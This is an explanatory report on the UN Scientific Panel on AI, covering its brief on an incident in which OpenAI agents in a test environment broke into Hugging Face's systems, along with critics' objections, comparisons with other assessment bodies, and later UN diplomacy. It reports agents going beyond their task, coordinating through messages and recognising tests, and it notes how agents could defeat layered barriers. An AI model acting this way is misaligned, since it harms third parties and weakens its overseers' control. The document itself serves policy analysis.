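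News coverage went further still. *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a UN News report carried by Global Issues, said that current "firewalls" were unravelling, although a firewall is only one kind of network filter. The headline also attributes a call for stronger safeguards to the Panel, but the brief makes no recommendations. The headline has some basis in the press release, where Qinghua Lu, a Panel member who works on AI engineering and safety, said that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones".

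### Safeguards from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity

Lu said these three fields had learned to manage high-risk systems through incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards. The brief also covers nuclear power.

Incident reporting lets one organisation learn from another's accidents. If an airline reports a near miss, other airlines can check their own aircraft for the same fault. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI sees a similar need in AI, because no single organisation or country observes enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. In this case, Hugging Face could see the attack on its systems, while OpenAI held the records of the agents that had carried it out, and five days passed between their public statements.

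METR and Redwood Research provided some independent scrutiny, but only after the damage was done. Outside reviewers might find the gaps in a test environment if they examined it before a company ran dangerous models there.

Layered safeguards, or "defence in depth", are several barriers arranged so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. The members favour this approach because neither alignment nor technical controls is known to work perfectly. If the barriers fail independently, three that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a thousand. But the failures are not independent if an agent searches for a way through each barrier in turn, or if hundreds of agents share what they have learned.

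The comparison with aviation is weakest here, because aircraft parts do not try to evade inspection. Cybersecurity is a closer match, because its defenders already expect an intelligent opponent. Lu acknowledged that existing practices may not be enough as agents become more capable, autonomous and difficult to monitor, and proposed adding "system-level assurance", meaning evidence that both the AI and the system around it are safe.

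### A matter of collective security?

The members also suggest that keeping AI safe may no longer be a job for companies alone, and may be becoming "a matter of collective security". At the UN, collective security means that states treat a threat to one of them as the concern of all. The Security Council is chiefly responsible for it, and Bengio attended a Council meeting on AI two days after the brief appeared.

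The Panel argues that a local failure could spread to other organisations and other countries. The incident shows that a failure can spread between organisations, because a fault in one company's tests led to a break-in at another. It is weaker evidence of spread between countries, because both companies are American. Sherman points out that the defence had an international element, since a Chinese open-source model offered a solution. This also supports cooperation between countries, but for a different reason from the Panel's.

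### Misalignment or corporate misbehaviour?

Tucker and colleagues first criticize the choice of case. They ask why the members took up this incident before any other, and why they treated it as a problem of AI agents in particular. To them it looks like a familiar failure of secure design and oversight that happened to involve an agent.

The late May warning supports them, as does the members' default interpretation that OpenAI neglected basic security. Yet the agents also mattered. A badly secured test of ordinary software leaves a hole that somebody else may exploit, but in this case the software being tested found the hole and used it. The panel can only study existing evidence, so it also had good reason to choose a case that is unusually well documented, with disclosures from both companies and an outside investigation. The members could have settled the matter by explaining how they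 select topics, as Tucker and Dignum had asked them to do in July.

The critics' second objection is to the framing. They argue that the system "did exactly what it was built to do" and so did not fail. In their view, harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforces few norms. They think that wording such as "agent activity caused" a piece of software to fail shifts the blame from the developer to the model. Salvaggio had made a similar objection to the *Preliminary Report*.

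Much of this is a dispute over words. OpenAI built the training process that produced the behaviour, but it did not intend its agents to attack another company. The Panel calls this gap between intention and result misalignment. The members also state in the brief that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". That wording assigns responsibility to the company clearly enough that it should satisfy the critics.

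Their argument is stronger when they show that the members did not keep to this rule. The brief describes agents that "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" to benefit the group, which the agents called a "sacrifice" in their messages. It also compares the agents' written reasoning to motivated reasoning, a term from human psychology for arguing oneself into a convenient conclusion. "Willingly" attributes a motive, but a model's written reasoning is uncertain evidence of how it reached a decision and even weaker evidence of a motive.

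But the critics also go too far when they say that such text reflects only what output is plausible given the training data and the context. Even if the messages arose that way, they had effects. If a message led other agents to join the attack, it helped cause the attack, whether or not it was intentional, and investigators would have been foolish to ignore it.

The disagreement over remedies matters more in practice. Tucker and colleagues want governments to hold companies liable for the harm they cause, and they accuse the Panel of preferring technical fixes. They argue that liability is already sufficient grounds for action and does not depend on a contested story about catastrophe.

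In the brief, the panel members call liability "one established way to place some costs of unsafe activity on those responsible", and say it gives companies, and potentially their insurers, a reason to prevent harm. They list three difficulties: proving causation, deciding what counts as reasonable care, and covering losses too large for a single firm. The first two look manageable in this case. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models carried out the attack, and a court could ask what a careful company would have done after its staff saw an agent on the message board. The third is more serious, because a company cannot fully compensate people for losses that exceed its assets.

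Liability complements technical controls, because a company that expects to pay for a break-in has a reason to buy better barriers. The critics object mainly to the brief's emphasis. The members may not recommend a liability law, but they had already called for legal incentives in July, so they could have given the subject more weight in a brief about a company's failure.

The last complaint is that the Panel itself is opaque. An earlier article, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), makes this case more fully. It argues that the Panel's value comes from its independence, and that the Panel had left unclear how it understands, secures and demonstrates that independence. The brief made the question more pressing because it was about a single company. Four days after the brief appeared, Ahmed published his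 findings about the Panel's links to AI companies' funders.

The brief shows little sign of favouring OpenAI, which it portrays as having neglected basic precautions and as a company that may be training its models in a dangerous way. The critics suspect a subtler benefit, since they believe that accounts of startling machine behaviour "hype the models" by making them seem more powerful. No evidence has emerged that donors influenced the text, but readers can't check this themselves while the members' declarations of interest remain unpublished.

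## How does the UN Scientific Panel differ from the climate panel and the International AI Safety Report?

The three bodies differ most in who decides the final text. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies founded in 1988, governments approve the summary of each report line by line. Under the original rules of the International AI Safety Report, its chair, Yoshua Bengio, decides the final wording. The 40 members of the UN Scientific Panel agree on the wording among themselves. All three bodies assess existing research instead of doing their own, and none of them recommends policies.

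| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | Governments nominate candidates, and an elected bureau selects from them | The chair | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Who reviews drafts | Outside experts, then experts and governments together | Outside specialists, government nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society | The members; the founding resolution sets no review procedure |
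| Do governments approve the text? | Yes, the summary line by line | No, their nominees only comment | No |
| How often it reports | Every five to seven years | About once a year | Once a year, plus thematic briefs |
| What it may cover | Climate change, within an outline that governments approve | General-purpose AI, since 2026 only its emerging risks | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |

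### How governments approve a climate report

The IPCC's 195 member governments elect the bureau that leads the work, agree on an outline for each report and nominate authors. The authors then write drafts without the governments and send them out for review. An older version of the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication* describes three stages of review. Outside experts comment first, normally for eight weeks. Experts and governments then comment on the next draft, and finally governments review the summary for policymakers.

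Governments endorse the climate panel's reports in one of three ways, which the IPCC (2024) calls approval, adoption and acceptance. They approve the summary, the part that ministers are most likely to read. Delegates must agree on it line by line, and the scientists who drafted it take part to make sure each change fits the evidence. Governments adopt the synthesis report, which combines the findings of several reports, section by section. They accept the long underlying chapters without debating the wording, confirming that the chapters give a comprehensive, objective and balanced view.

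Governments therefore have more influence over what the reports emphasize than over the evidence in them. They cannot rewrite a chapter, although its authors may still change it after acceptance to match the approved summary. Some governments have also tried to keep subjects out of the outline. According to *Governmental Approval*, a study of the approval process from Cambridge University Press, oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" to divert attention from the main causes of climate change. *Politics of Approval*, from the same publisher, reports that delegates often receive the final draft of the summary only a day, or even an hour, before the approval session. Large delegations presumably cope with this better than small ones.

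A government can't easily dismiss a summary that it has approved, but the approval process is slow. In late 2025, governments again postponed a decision on when the climate panel's next reports should appear. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that many wanted all three main reports ready for a 2028 review of progress under the Paris climate agreement, while others wanted more time to read the drafts.

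A cycle of five to seven years would be too slow for AI. A panel that had started work when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 would publish its report between late 2027 and late 2029.

### What the chair of the Safety Report decides

When the UK government set up the Safety Report, it named the IPCC as an inspiration for the guiding principles but left out approval by governments. The rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) give the chair "final decision-making authority" over the scope, the choice of writers and the content, including the wording. The chair also appoints the senior advisers.

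Governments take part in the International AI Safety Report through its Expert Advisory Panel, which should meet at least twice for each report to comment on drafts. If members disagree, the chair and the secretariat look for a consensus, and if they can't find one, the chair decides. A member who still objects can have a note added to the report. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, describe such a case, in which Ireland's representative thought the general tone of the May 2024 interim report was "excessively negative".

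The UK wrote these rules for the first report and planned to review them before later ones. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a more collective arrangement for the 2026 edition, in which the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content, while Bengio led the team and kept ultimate responsibility. The change may matter little if the chair still picks the writers.

Twenty-nine countries and three international organisations nominated experts for the 2026 edition, and many of these experts are officials. The UK government's July 2025 list, *International AI Safety Report*, names nominees from 28 countries, more than half of whom worked for ministries or other state bodies. France, for example, nominated its national coordinator for AI. Others were professors, and Japan chose Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, who had sat on the UN Advisory Body.

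Officials are well placed to take the findings back to their ministries, and the UK expects every representative to promote the report at home. But officials are closer to their governments than most members of the UN Scientific Panel are, so it is important that they can only comment on the report.

The United States had a nominee in July 2025, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce, but the country is not on the list in the 2026 edition. Bengio said the United States had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to sign the final version.

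The International AI Safety Report also lists 18 reviewers from industry, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These reviewers can correct mistakes about products that outsiders cannot inspect, but they also get an early chance to argue against unwelcome findings. At the UN Scientific Panel, employees of four large technology companies have a stronger position because they help write its report.

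### Credibility, usefulness and legitimacy

An expert advisory panel has to balance scientific credibility, usefulness to governments and political legitimacy. Its credibility depends on experts being free to report what the evidence shows. To be useful, its reports have to answer governments' questions in time for a decision. They are legitimate if governments, including those that dislike the findings, accept them as a fair basis for that decision. Letting governments help with the drafting makes a report more legitimate, but it takes longer and may weaken the conclusions. Critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise.

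Pouget and colleagues wrote their analysis after a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They concluded that no single institution could achieve all of these aims for AI. A narrow report on the dangers of advanced AI would frustrate countries that care more about sharing in the benefits, while a broad one would be slower and give governments more to disagree about. Limiting authors to peer-reviewed research would exclude much of the newest evidence, some of which only companies hold.

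They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would publish a broad one every few years and involve governments closely, as the IPCC does. Independent scientists would write a narrower one every year on the risks of advanced AI. A permanent host outside the UN would support the scientists. This host could be, for example, the OECD, the network of national AI safety institutes or the International Science Council, an association of scientific bodies.

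Governments followed only half of this advice. The yearly independent report continued, although the UK still helps to run its secretariat. But for the UN, governments created a panel that also reports every year and whose reports do not need their approval. It resembles the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, whose drafts governments review but do not approve. Pouget and colleagues had considered that committee's model but thought it would work less well for AI. Radiation science is fairly stable, while AI changes quickly. The committee also has scientists from only 31 countries and avoids economic questions, whereas AI is closely tied to trade and security.

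As a result, there are now two fast, independent assessments of AI, and none that governments helped to write.

Tony Oweke, a former negotiator for developing countries, compared the UN Scientific Panel with the older climate and biodiversity panels, the IPCC and IPBES, in a June 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations. At the older panels, a plenary of all member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and decisions, and a smaller bureau applies them. The UN Scientific Panel has no plenary, so its co-chairs and vice-chairs have to do both. The older panels' long cycles also give many experts time to check drafts. Oweke warns that the UN Scientific Panel's thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

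He thinks the members can earn legitimacy by deciding openly how they work, showing that they are independent, and representing diverse views. He does not conclude that governments should approve the text. To be credible, the members need rigorous methods for choosing evidence and reviewing drafts, and they have to keep up with the technology.

Good procedure binds governments less tightly than approving the text does, because a government that only trusts the authors can stop trusting them when it dislikes a finding. But line-by-line approval would probably be too slow for this field, since a summary that took years to negotiate would describe AI models that nobody used any more. Pouget and colleagues themselves admitted that the IPCC model might be too ambitious, because later attempts to copy it had gained less traction and the IPCC was becoming more politicised.

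There are options in between. IPBES spends about three years on each assessment, and its member governments usually examine the summary in less detail than the IPCC's do. It also allows the use of government reports, local knowledge and other sources without peer review, which would suit AI research. The UN Scientific Panel could take a smaller step by letting governments comment on a draft, then publishing the comments and its replies. That would take weeks rather than years and give no government a veto.

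A different design might not have won over the United States, which voted against the UN Scientific Panel's members and withheld its support from the 2026 Safety Report within about two weeks. The panel and the report give governments quite different roles, so the United States was probably not objecting to the details of either design.

### Do Bengio's two reports duplicate each other?

Bengio has less power at the UN than at the Safety Report. He co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, the General Assembly chose his colleagues, and any of them can refuse to sign. But the two groups overlap. UN panel members Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. Another member, Balaraman Ravindran, was India's nominee to the Safety Report's Expert Advisory Panel in July 2025, and the UN's nominee was Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat.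 Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, helps run the Safety Report's secretariat, and several people from its community contributed to the UN report.

The 2026 Safety Report covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most capable AI, and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The report says this narrower scope is meant to complement broader assessments, including the UN Scientific Panel's. It came out in early February, days before the General Assembly appointed the panel's members.

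The UN report and the Safety Report both cover AI's capabilities, the difficulty of testing it, cyberattacks, biological misuse, persuasion, jobs and loss of control. The UN report also covers bias, privacy, the environment, farming, minority languages and children's rights. The Safety Report has much more on how developers manage risk, and includes forecasts and four scenarios for AI in 2030 from the OECD.

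Tucker and colleagues complained in July that the UN Scientific Panel had emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covered harms from existing systems much less thoroughly. They noted that this emphasis mirrors the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. They named nobody, but Bengio is the obvious example. The complaint is partly fair. The panel warns of "catastrophic outcomes" in its executive summary and has not explained how it ranked its topics. However, two of the seven chapters of findings cover human rights, culture and child safety, and most of the harms they describe have already happened.

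The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites the International AI Safety Report in at least seven places and lists it twice in its references under different numbers. The Panel relies on it for the claims that the public largely depends on developers' goodwill for safety and that current governance instruments are insufficient. When both reports make one of these claims, the Panel is repeating the Safety Report's assessment, so governments do not have two independent findings.

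This borrowing also helps because the UN Scientific Panel's members had about a month and a half to write, too little time to review the whole field again. Pouget and colleagues had hoped that a technical report would feed into the UN's work in this way, and suggested shared advisers and observer seats to help. But they also warned the UN not to rely only on that report, because countries that had no part in it might then reject the UN's report. That risk is real, since most of the UN's 193 member states have no seat on the Expert Advisory Panel.

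### What the two reports say about loss of control

In February, the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, said that "current systems lack the capabilities" to cause a loss of control, although AI was improving at relevant skills, such as working autonomously. In July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, also under Bengio's leadership, wrote that the risk "grows significantly" as people give systems more freedom to act, and that existing oversight cannot manage it adequately. The Panel appears to treat loss of control as a present danger, whereas the report treated it as a future one five months earlier.

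Much of the difference comes from their definitions of loss of control. The Safety Report defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The UN Scientific Panel's definition, which its members published only in September, requires just a lack of reliable control. The Hugging Face incident arguably meets the panel's definition, but it doesn't meet the Safety Report's because OpenAI was able to stop the agents.

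The Safety Report used evidence from before December 2025, so it could not take account of Anthropic's Mythos, which the UN report did. The UN Scientific Panel also linked loss of control to AI's growing part in its own development. It argued that if AI speeds up AI research, people may have to control systems that "might eventually outsmart humans". The Safety Report's summary lists such an acceleration as one of several plausible paths to 2030, alongside steady progress and a plateau.

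Both groups agree that the problem is hard to detect, partly because models increasingly recognise tests.

The Safety Report covers loss of control in more detail, in a section of about eight pages, whereas the UN report has only short passages in several chapters. But the Safety Report's February reassurance is now weaker, because the agents in the Hugging Face incident showed several of the abilities a system would need to become impossible to stop. The reassurance may still hold under the strict definition.

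## What have governments done with the UN experts' advice?

Governments have carried out two of the UN Advisory Body's seven recommendations by creating a scientific panel and a policy dialogue. They have not carried out any of the other five in the form the body proposed. Officials cite the UN Scientific Panel's findings, but by early December 2026 there was no clear case of a government changing a decision because of them.

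### What became of the seven recommendations?

Member states adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. The Compact is a political agreement, not a legally binding treaty. Its five objectives cover subjects including internet access and data. The last, on AI governance, includes the promise to create the panel and the Global Dialogue.

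Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) describes the Compact as formally incorporating these two recommendations. The Compact does include both, but governments had already been negotiating it for months when the Advisory Body published its final report, three days before they adopted the Compact. They probably took the idea from the interim report of December 2023, which put building scientific consensus first among the tasks for new institutions.

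| Recommendation | State in December 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| International scientific panel | Carried out | The General Assembly created it in 2025 and appointed 40 members in 2026 |
| Policy dialogue | Carried out, with fewer meetings | Governments meet once a year instead of twice |
| AI standards exchange | Reduced to an appeal | Governments called on standards bodies to work together on AI |
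| Capacity development network | Partly replaced | Governments preferred existing UN programmes, and the UN launched an AI Resource Hub |
| Global fund for AI | Still a proposal | Governments asked the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options |
| Global AI data framework | Passed to another body | Governments asked a UN commission to form a working group on data governance |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Set up in another form | The UN opened an office for all digital technology |

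Governments also changed the dialogue that they accepted. The Advisory Body wanted countries to use it to voluntarily share serious AI incidents, but incidents are not among the seven topics that the UN General Assembly listed for the Dialogue.

The fund has made the least progress. In the Compact, governments asked Guterres to suggest voluntary ways to fund AI capacity-building, taking the Advisory Body's idea into account, but committed nobody to pay. In July 2026, Fudan University still listed how to finance and run the fund among the questions that needed early study. That month, Guterres promised to set out proposals "soon" to help countries build capacity (UN Secretary-General's *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026)). The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, told the Dialogue that existing commitments need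 "financing & measurable progress" (*SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026)).

The General Assembly spoke of "leveraging existing" mechanisms for the capacity network. *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* (Richardson, 2026) reports that the UN launched its AI Resource Hub on 7 July. The hub may help countries find support, but the Advisory Body had wanted a network of training centres that also offered data and computing power.

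The UN's new digital office and the working group on data both cover more than the Advisory Body had in mind. The office, which Amandeep Gill heads, replaced his earlier one in January 2025 and deals with digital technology in general. The working group discusses data governance for development, whereas the Advisory Body was mainly interested in data for training AI.

Governments created the Panel and the Dialogue but not a fund or common principles for training data, probably in large part because the first two required less of them. Both rely on existing UN resources and donations, and governments are free to ignore them. A fund would have needed far more money, and common principles might have limited what companies and states could do with training data.

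### Who came to the first Global Dialogue?

Delegations from 163 countries attended the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. All 193 member states were invited, but Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) incorrectly write in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that all of them sat at the same table. Over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations from outside government attended. The total number of participants is less certain, as CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 and EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) gives more than 4,200.

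The co-chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Six months of consultations before the meeting produced over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The UN Scientific Panel's main warning is about safeguards, so the groups most interested in it are not the ones who make decisions at the UN.

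Guterres named four priorities in his opening speech: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026)). He also proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge and asked for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. He renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons, though the Dialogue's remit covers only non-military AI.

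The Panel presented its *Preliminary Report* in a plenary session on the first day. Bengio and Ressa again declined to recommend policies. Tanner and colleagues also summarise a closed discussion among policy specialists on 23 July. Some participants thought the report had given the UN a diagnosis that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building, while others found the Geneva debate abstract.

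That first opinion is the best evidence that the Panel influenced the meeting, but the Panel did not put safety on the agenda. The General Assembly had put "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI at the top of its list of topics in August 2025, before the Panel had any members. The Panel's report may still have improved the discussion of safety.

### Where did governments differ?

The United States took part only at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House's science and technology office, stressed adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. Speaking for the EU, Roberto Viola, who runs the European Commission's digital department, emphasised the need for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. His remarks supported the kind of work the Panel does, but they don't show that the EU will act on the Panel's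 evidence.

China wanted AI to be governed mainly through the UN, with a focus on capacity-building. Its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, also defended digital sovereignty, which he described as each country's right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides (*China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026)). Later that month, at a conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed in 2025. No Western country signed, according to participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise. China therefore supports the UN's process while building an organisation that could compete with it.

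Countries divided less neatly over whether to mention human rights. EJIL: Talk!, the blog of an international law journal, compared the statements countries submitted. The EU, Australia and Uruguay mentioned AI grounded in international human rights law. The statement by the Group of 77 and China did not refer to human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither Türkiye nor Japan mentioned human rights.

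EJIL: Talk! concludes that countries disagree about the need for an approach based on human rights. However, leaving out that phrase is weak evidence of opposition to the approach. Uruguay, which had spoken for the Group of 77 earlier in the year, went further in its own statement in Geneva than the bloc did. The bloc has more than 130 members and can say only what they all accept, so it may have left out the phrase because they disagreed or simply because they were more interested in access to technology.

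EJIL: Talk! describes universal access as the theme most likely to lead to commitments, because it fits the UN's work on development. Developing countries have wanted wider access for years. But without the means to check AI systems, wider access could spread the risks that the Panel describes. According to eTrade for all, Urvashi Aneja, director of the Digital Futures Lab in Goa, India, told the Dialogue that the lack of "oversight capacity" was one of the least-discussed divides. Countries need people who can evaluate a system before a ministry buys it, and rules for reporting its failures afterwards.

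### What did the co-chairs conclude?

López and Tammsaar published an 18-page summary on 8 September, two months after the meeting (Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026)). It is the co-chairs' own account of the discussion and does not commit any government. They saw "emerging convergence" in four areas, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists:

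- AI holds great promise, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and that countries build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern AI.
- Governments and others must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life cycle of an AI system.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring everyone together.

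One of the four areas is devoted to human rights and children. Safety appears only as a general need to weigh risks, and human oversight does not appear at all, although both were themes of the sessions in Geneva. Panellists there said that AI safety systems often lack supporting evidence and sufficient human oversight. None of the four areas corresponds to the Panel's central finding, which concerned safeguards.

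The co-chairs' call for countries to build "capacity, not access alone" does resemble the Panel's argument in July that the AI divide depends on the power to influence the technology as well as access to it. But governments had already ranked capacity-building first in the consultations, so the Panel gave them useful evidence for that priority but didn't change their minds.

According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups wanted the summary to be more specific and include prohibitions on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, lethal uses of AI, and AI that enhances chemical, biological or nuclear threats. None of these prohibitions is among the four areas of convergence.

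### What happened at the Security Council?

The Security Council has 15 members and, unlike the General Assembly, can make decisions that bind all states. It had debated AI before, including in September 2025 under South Korea's presidency (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). Its meeting on 23 September 2026 was the first to focus specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026).

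France held the Security Council presidency that month and arranged the meeting as a briefing, chaired by its foreign minister. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes France's argument that AI gives more people access to expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry that they could use for harm, which would make the technology a matter for the Council.

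Bengio spoke alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. He told the Council that AI agents had taken actions "that would be crimes if committed by a human", according to the text he published as *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. He asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Stanciuc reports that he also called for licensing frontier AI (the most advanced models).

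Bengio made these requests for himself, not for the Panel. But the press introduced him as its co-chair, and the Panel had published its brief on the OpenAI agents two days earlier. A government that dislikes licensing could now accuse the Panel of being political, which Bengio had wanted to avoid, even though the other 39 members had not endorsed licensing.

The executives also wanted international rules. Altman said that decisions about AI "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (BNN Bloomberg, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). He proposed common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and faster incident reporting. Amodei suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, with ways for states to verify one another's compliance. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger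 governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports both men's proposals.

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, disagreed about what should follow. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Either country can veto a Security Council resolution, so binding rules would need a compromise between them.

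The break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents during the summer are a likelier reason for the Council's meeting than the Panel's brief. The brief came two days before the meeting, which is too short a time to arrange a meeting of ministers and chief executives, but it could inform what speakers said.

The Center on International Cooperation also describes a "narrow US–China deal on AI incidents". The deal is closer to a decision than anything said at the Council, and it concerns a problem the Panel had raised, but the incidents alone gave both governments enough reason to make a deal. The broader debate at the General Assembly that month is no clearer as evidence of the Panel's influence. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches, compared with five delegations four years earlier, but a speech can mention AI without drawing on the Panel or changing a policy.

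The General Assembly has hardly used its right to question the Panel. The co-chairs briefed the Assembly in June, before the Panel had published anything, and no report of a second exchange had appeared by early December. Governments heard the findings in Geneva, but they have apparently not yet questioned the co-chairs in the Assembly about the finished report or the September brief.

### What happens next?

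| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 and 4 May 2027 | Second Global Dialogue in New York, where the Panel presents its next annual report |
| Before the review | Governments hold talks on common understandings |
| Between September 2027 and September 2028 | Review of the Global Digital Compact, at which the Assembly may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue |
| 11 February 2029 | The terms of the Panel's current members end |

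The next report should be fuller than the hurried *Preliminary Report*. Tanner and colleagues say the Panel also planned briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. The brief on governance instruments could be especially useful to governments, because it would address a gap the Panel listed in July.

On 16 October 2026, the President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea as co-chairs of the second Dialogue. They have a harder job than López and Tammsaar, who only had to summarise what others said. The new co-chairs must lead the talks between governments on common understandings, and the result will feed into the review of the Compact.

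The Center on International Cooperation points out that a forum that includes every country has more legitimacy than a small group, but its members find it harder to agree on more than the minimum they all accept. Protecting children and widening access to AI look like the easiest subjects to agree on. Safety is harder, since the United States opposes global governance and many developing countries have other priorities.

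These talks will be a better test of the Panel's influence than the speeches of 2026. The Panel will have changed a decision if governments agree to something they had resisted, such as common rules for reporting incidents, and give its evidence as a reason. If they welcome its report but repeat their earlier positions, they will only have cited its advice.

Tanner and colleagues place the review of the Compact in May 2027, but the resolution assigns it to the General Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027 and lasts a year. The Assembly does not have to decide anything about the Panel during that session. The resolution sets no end date for the Panel, and it does not specify what happens if governments decide nothing or whether members can serve again. Without a new decision, the Panel could therefore still formally exist in 2029 but have no members.

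The Dialogue's future is also unclear. Some participants in the July discussion believed governments had authorised only one more meeting. The resolution specifies the location only for 2026 and 2027, but it says the Dialogue meets every year, alternating between Geneva and New York.

Guterres, who championed both bodies, leaves office at the end of 2026. His successor will become responsible for the secretariat's support and, if the Assembly keeps the present procedure, for recommending the next members. The United States has no veto in the General Assembly, so it could not block a renewal alone. But a renewal would not pay for meetings or staff, so the Panel would still need donors.

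## Who gives the European Parliament expert advice on AI risk?

Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) get advice on AI from several sources, but Parliament has no standing panel of outside AI experts like the UN Scientific Panel. STOA, a body made up of MEPs, commissions studies from research institutes. Parliament's research service and policy departments write or commission others, often at a committee's request. Committees also question specialists at hearings, and from 2020 to 2022 a temporary committee dealt only with AI. In 2020 STOA created an advisory board for a single parliamentary term, which is the closest Parliament has come to having a panel of experts.

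Nobody gives the European Parliament a yearly review of the evidence on AI like the one the UN's 40 experts give governments. The AI Act scientific panel does not do this, because the European Commission set it up to help enforce the Act.

### How STOA orders a study

In October 1985, Parliament adopted a report by the German MEP Rolf Linkohr that called for an office to assess scientific and technological options. STOA started as a pilot project in March 1987 and became permanent in September 1988, according to STOA's *History and mission*. Eleven parliamentary committees, including those for industry, legal affairs and civil liberties, nominate STOA's members for renewable terms of two and a half years. One of Parliament's vice-presidents is also automatically a member.

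The members elect a chair and two vice-chairs. In October 2024 they re-elected Christian Ehler, a German Christian Democrat, as chair. Filote and Furman list Lina Gálvez, a Spanish social democrat, and Ivars Ijabs, a Latvian liberal, as vice-chairs. The vice-president responsible for STOA, Victor Negrescu, is a Romanian social democrat. All four leaders come from Parliament's centrist groups.

Any MEP or parliamentary body can propose a study. STOA's members then decide whether to go ahead, at meetings the public can watch online. Other MEPs may join the discussion but cannot vote.

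Outside researchers carry out studies for Parliament's Scientific and Technological Options Assessment unit (STOA). Under rules adopted in 2004, Parliament chooses a contractor through a public call for tenders, and the contractor must assemble a team from scientific institutions in several member states (CORDIS's *New rules for Parliament's Scientific and Technological Options Assessment unit*). Before that, Parliament kept a list of interested organisations and individuals, which it renewed every three years. A group of European institutes led by ITAS, a technology assessment institute in Karlsruhe, Germany, has won the tender more than once (ITAS's *Policy advice to the European Parliament*). The group works under a framework contract, which lets STOA order a series of studies without a new competition for each.

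Under STOA's rules, its studies should identify "the options for the best courses of action". Its researchers may therefore tell politicians which measures they favour, while members of the UN Scientific Panel may only describe the choices.

### The Centre for AI and its advisory board

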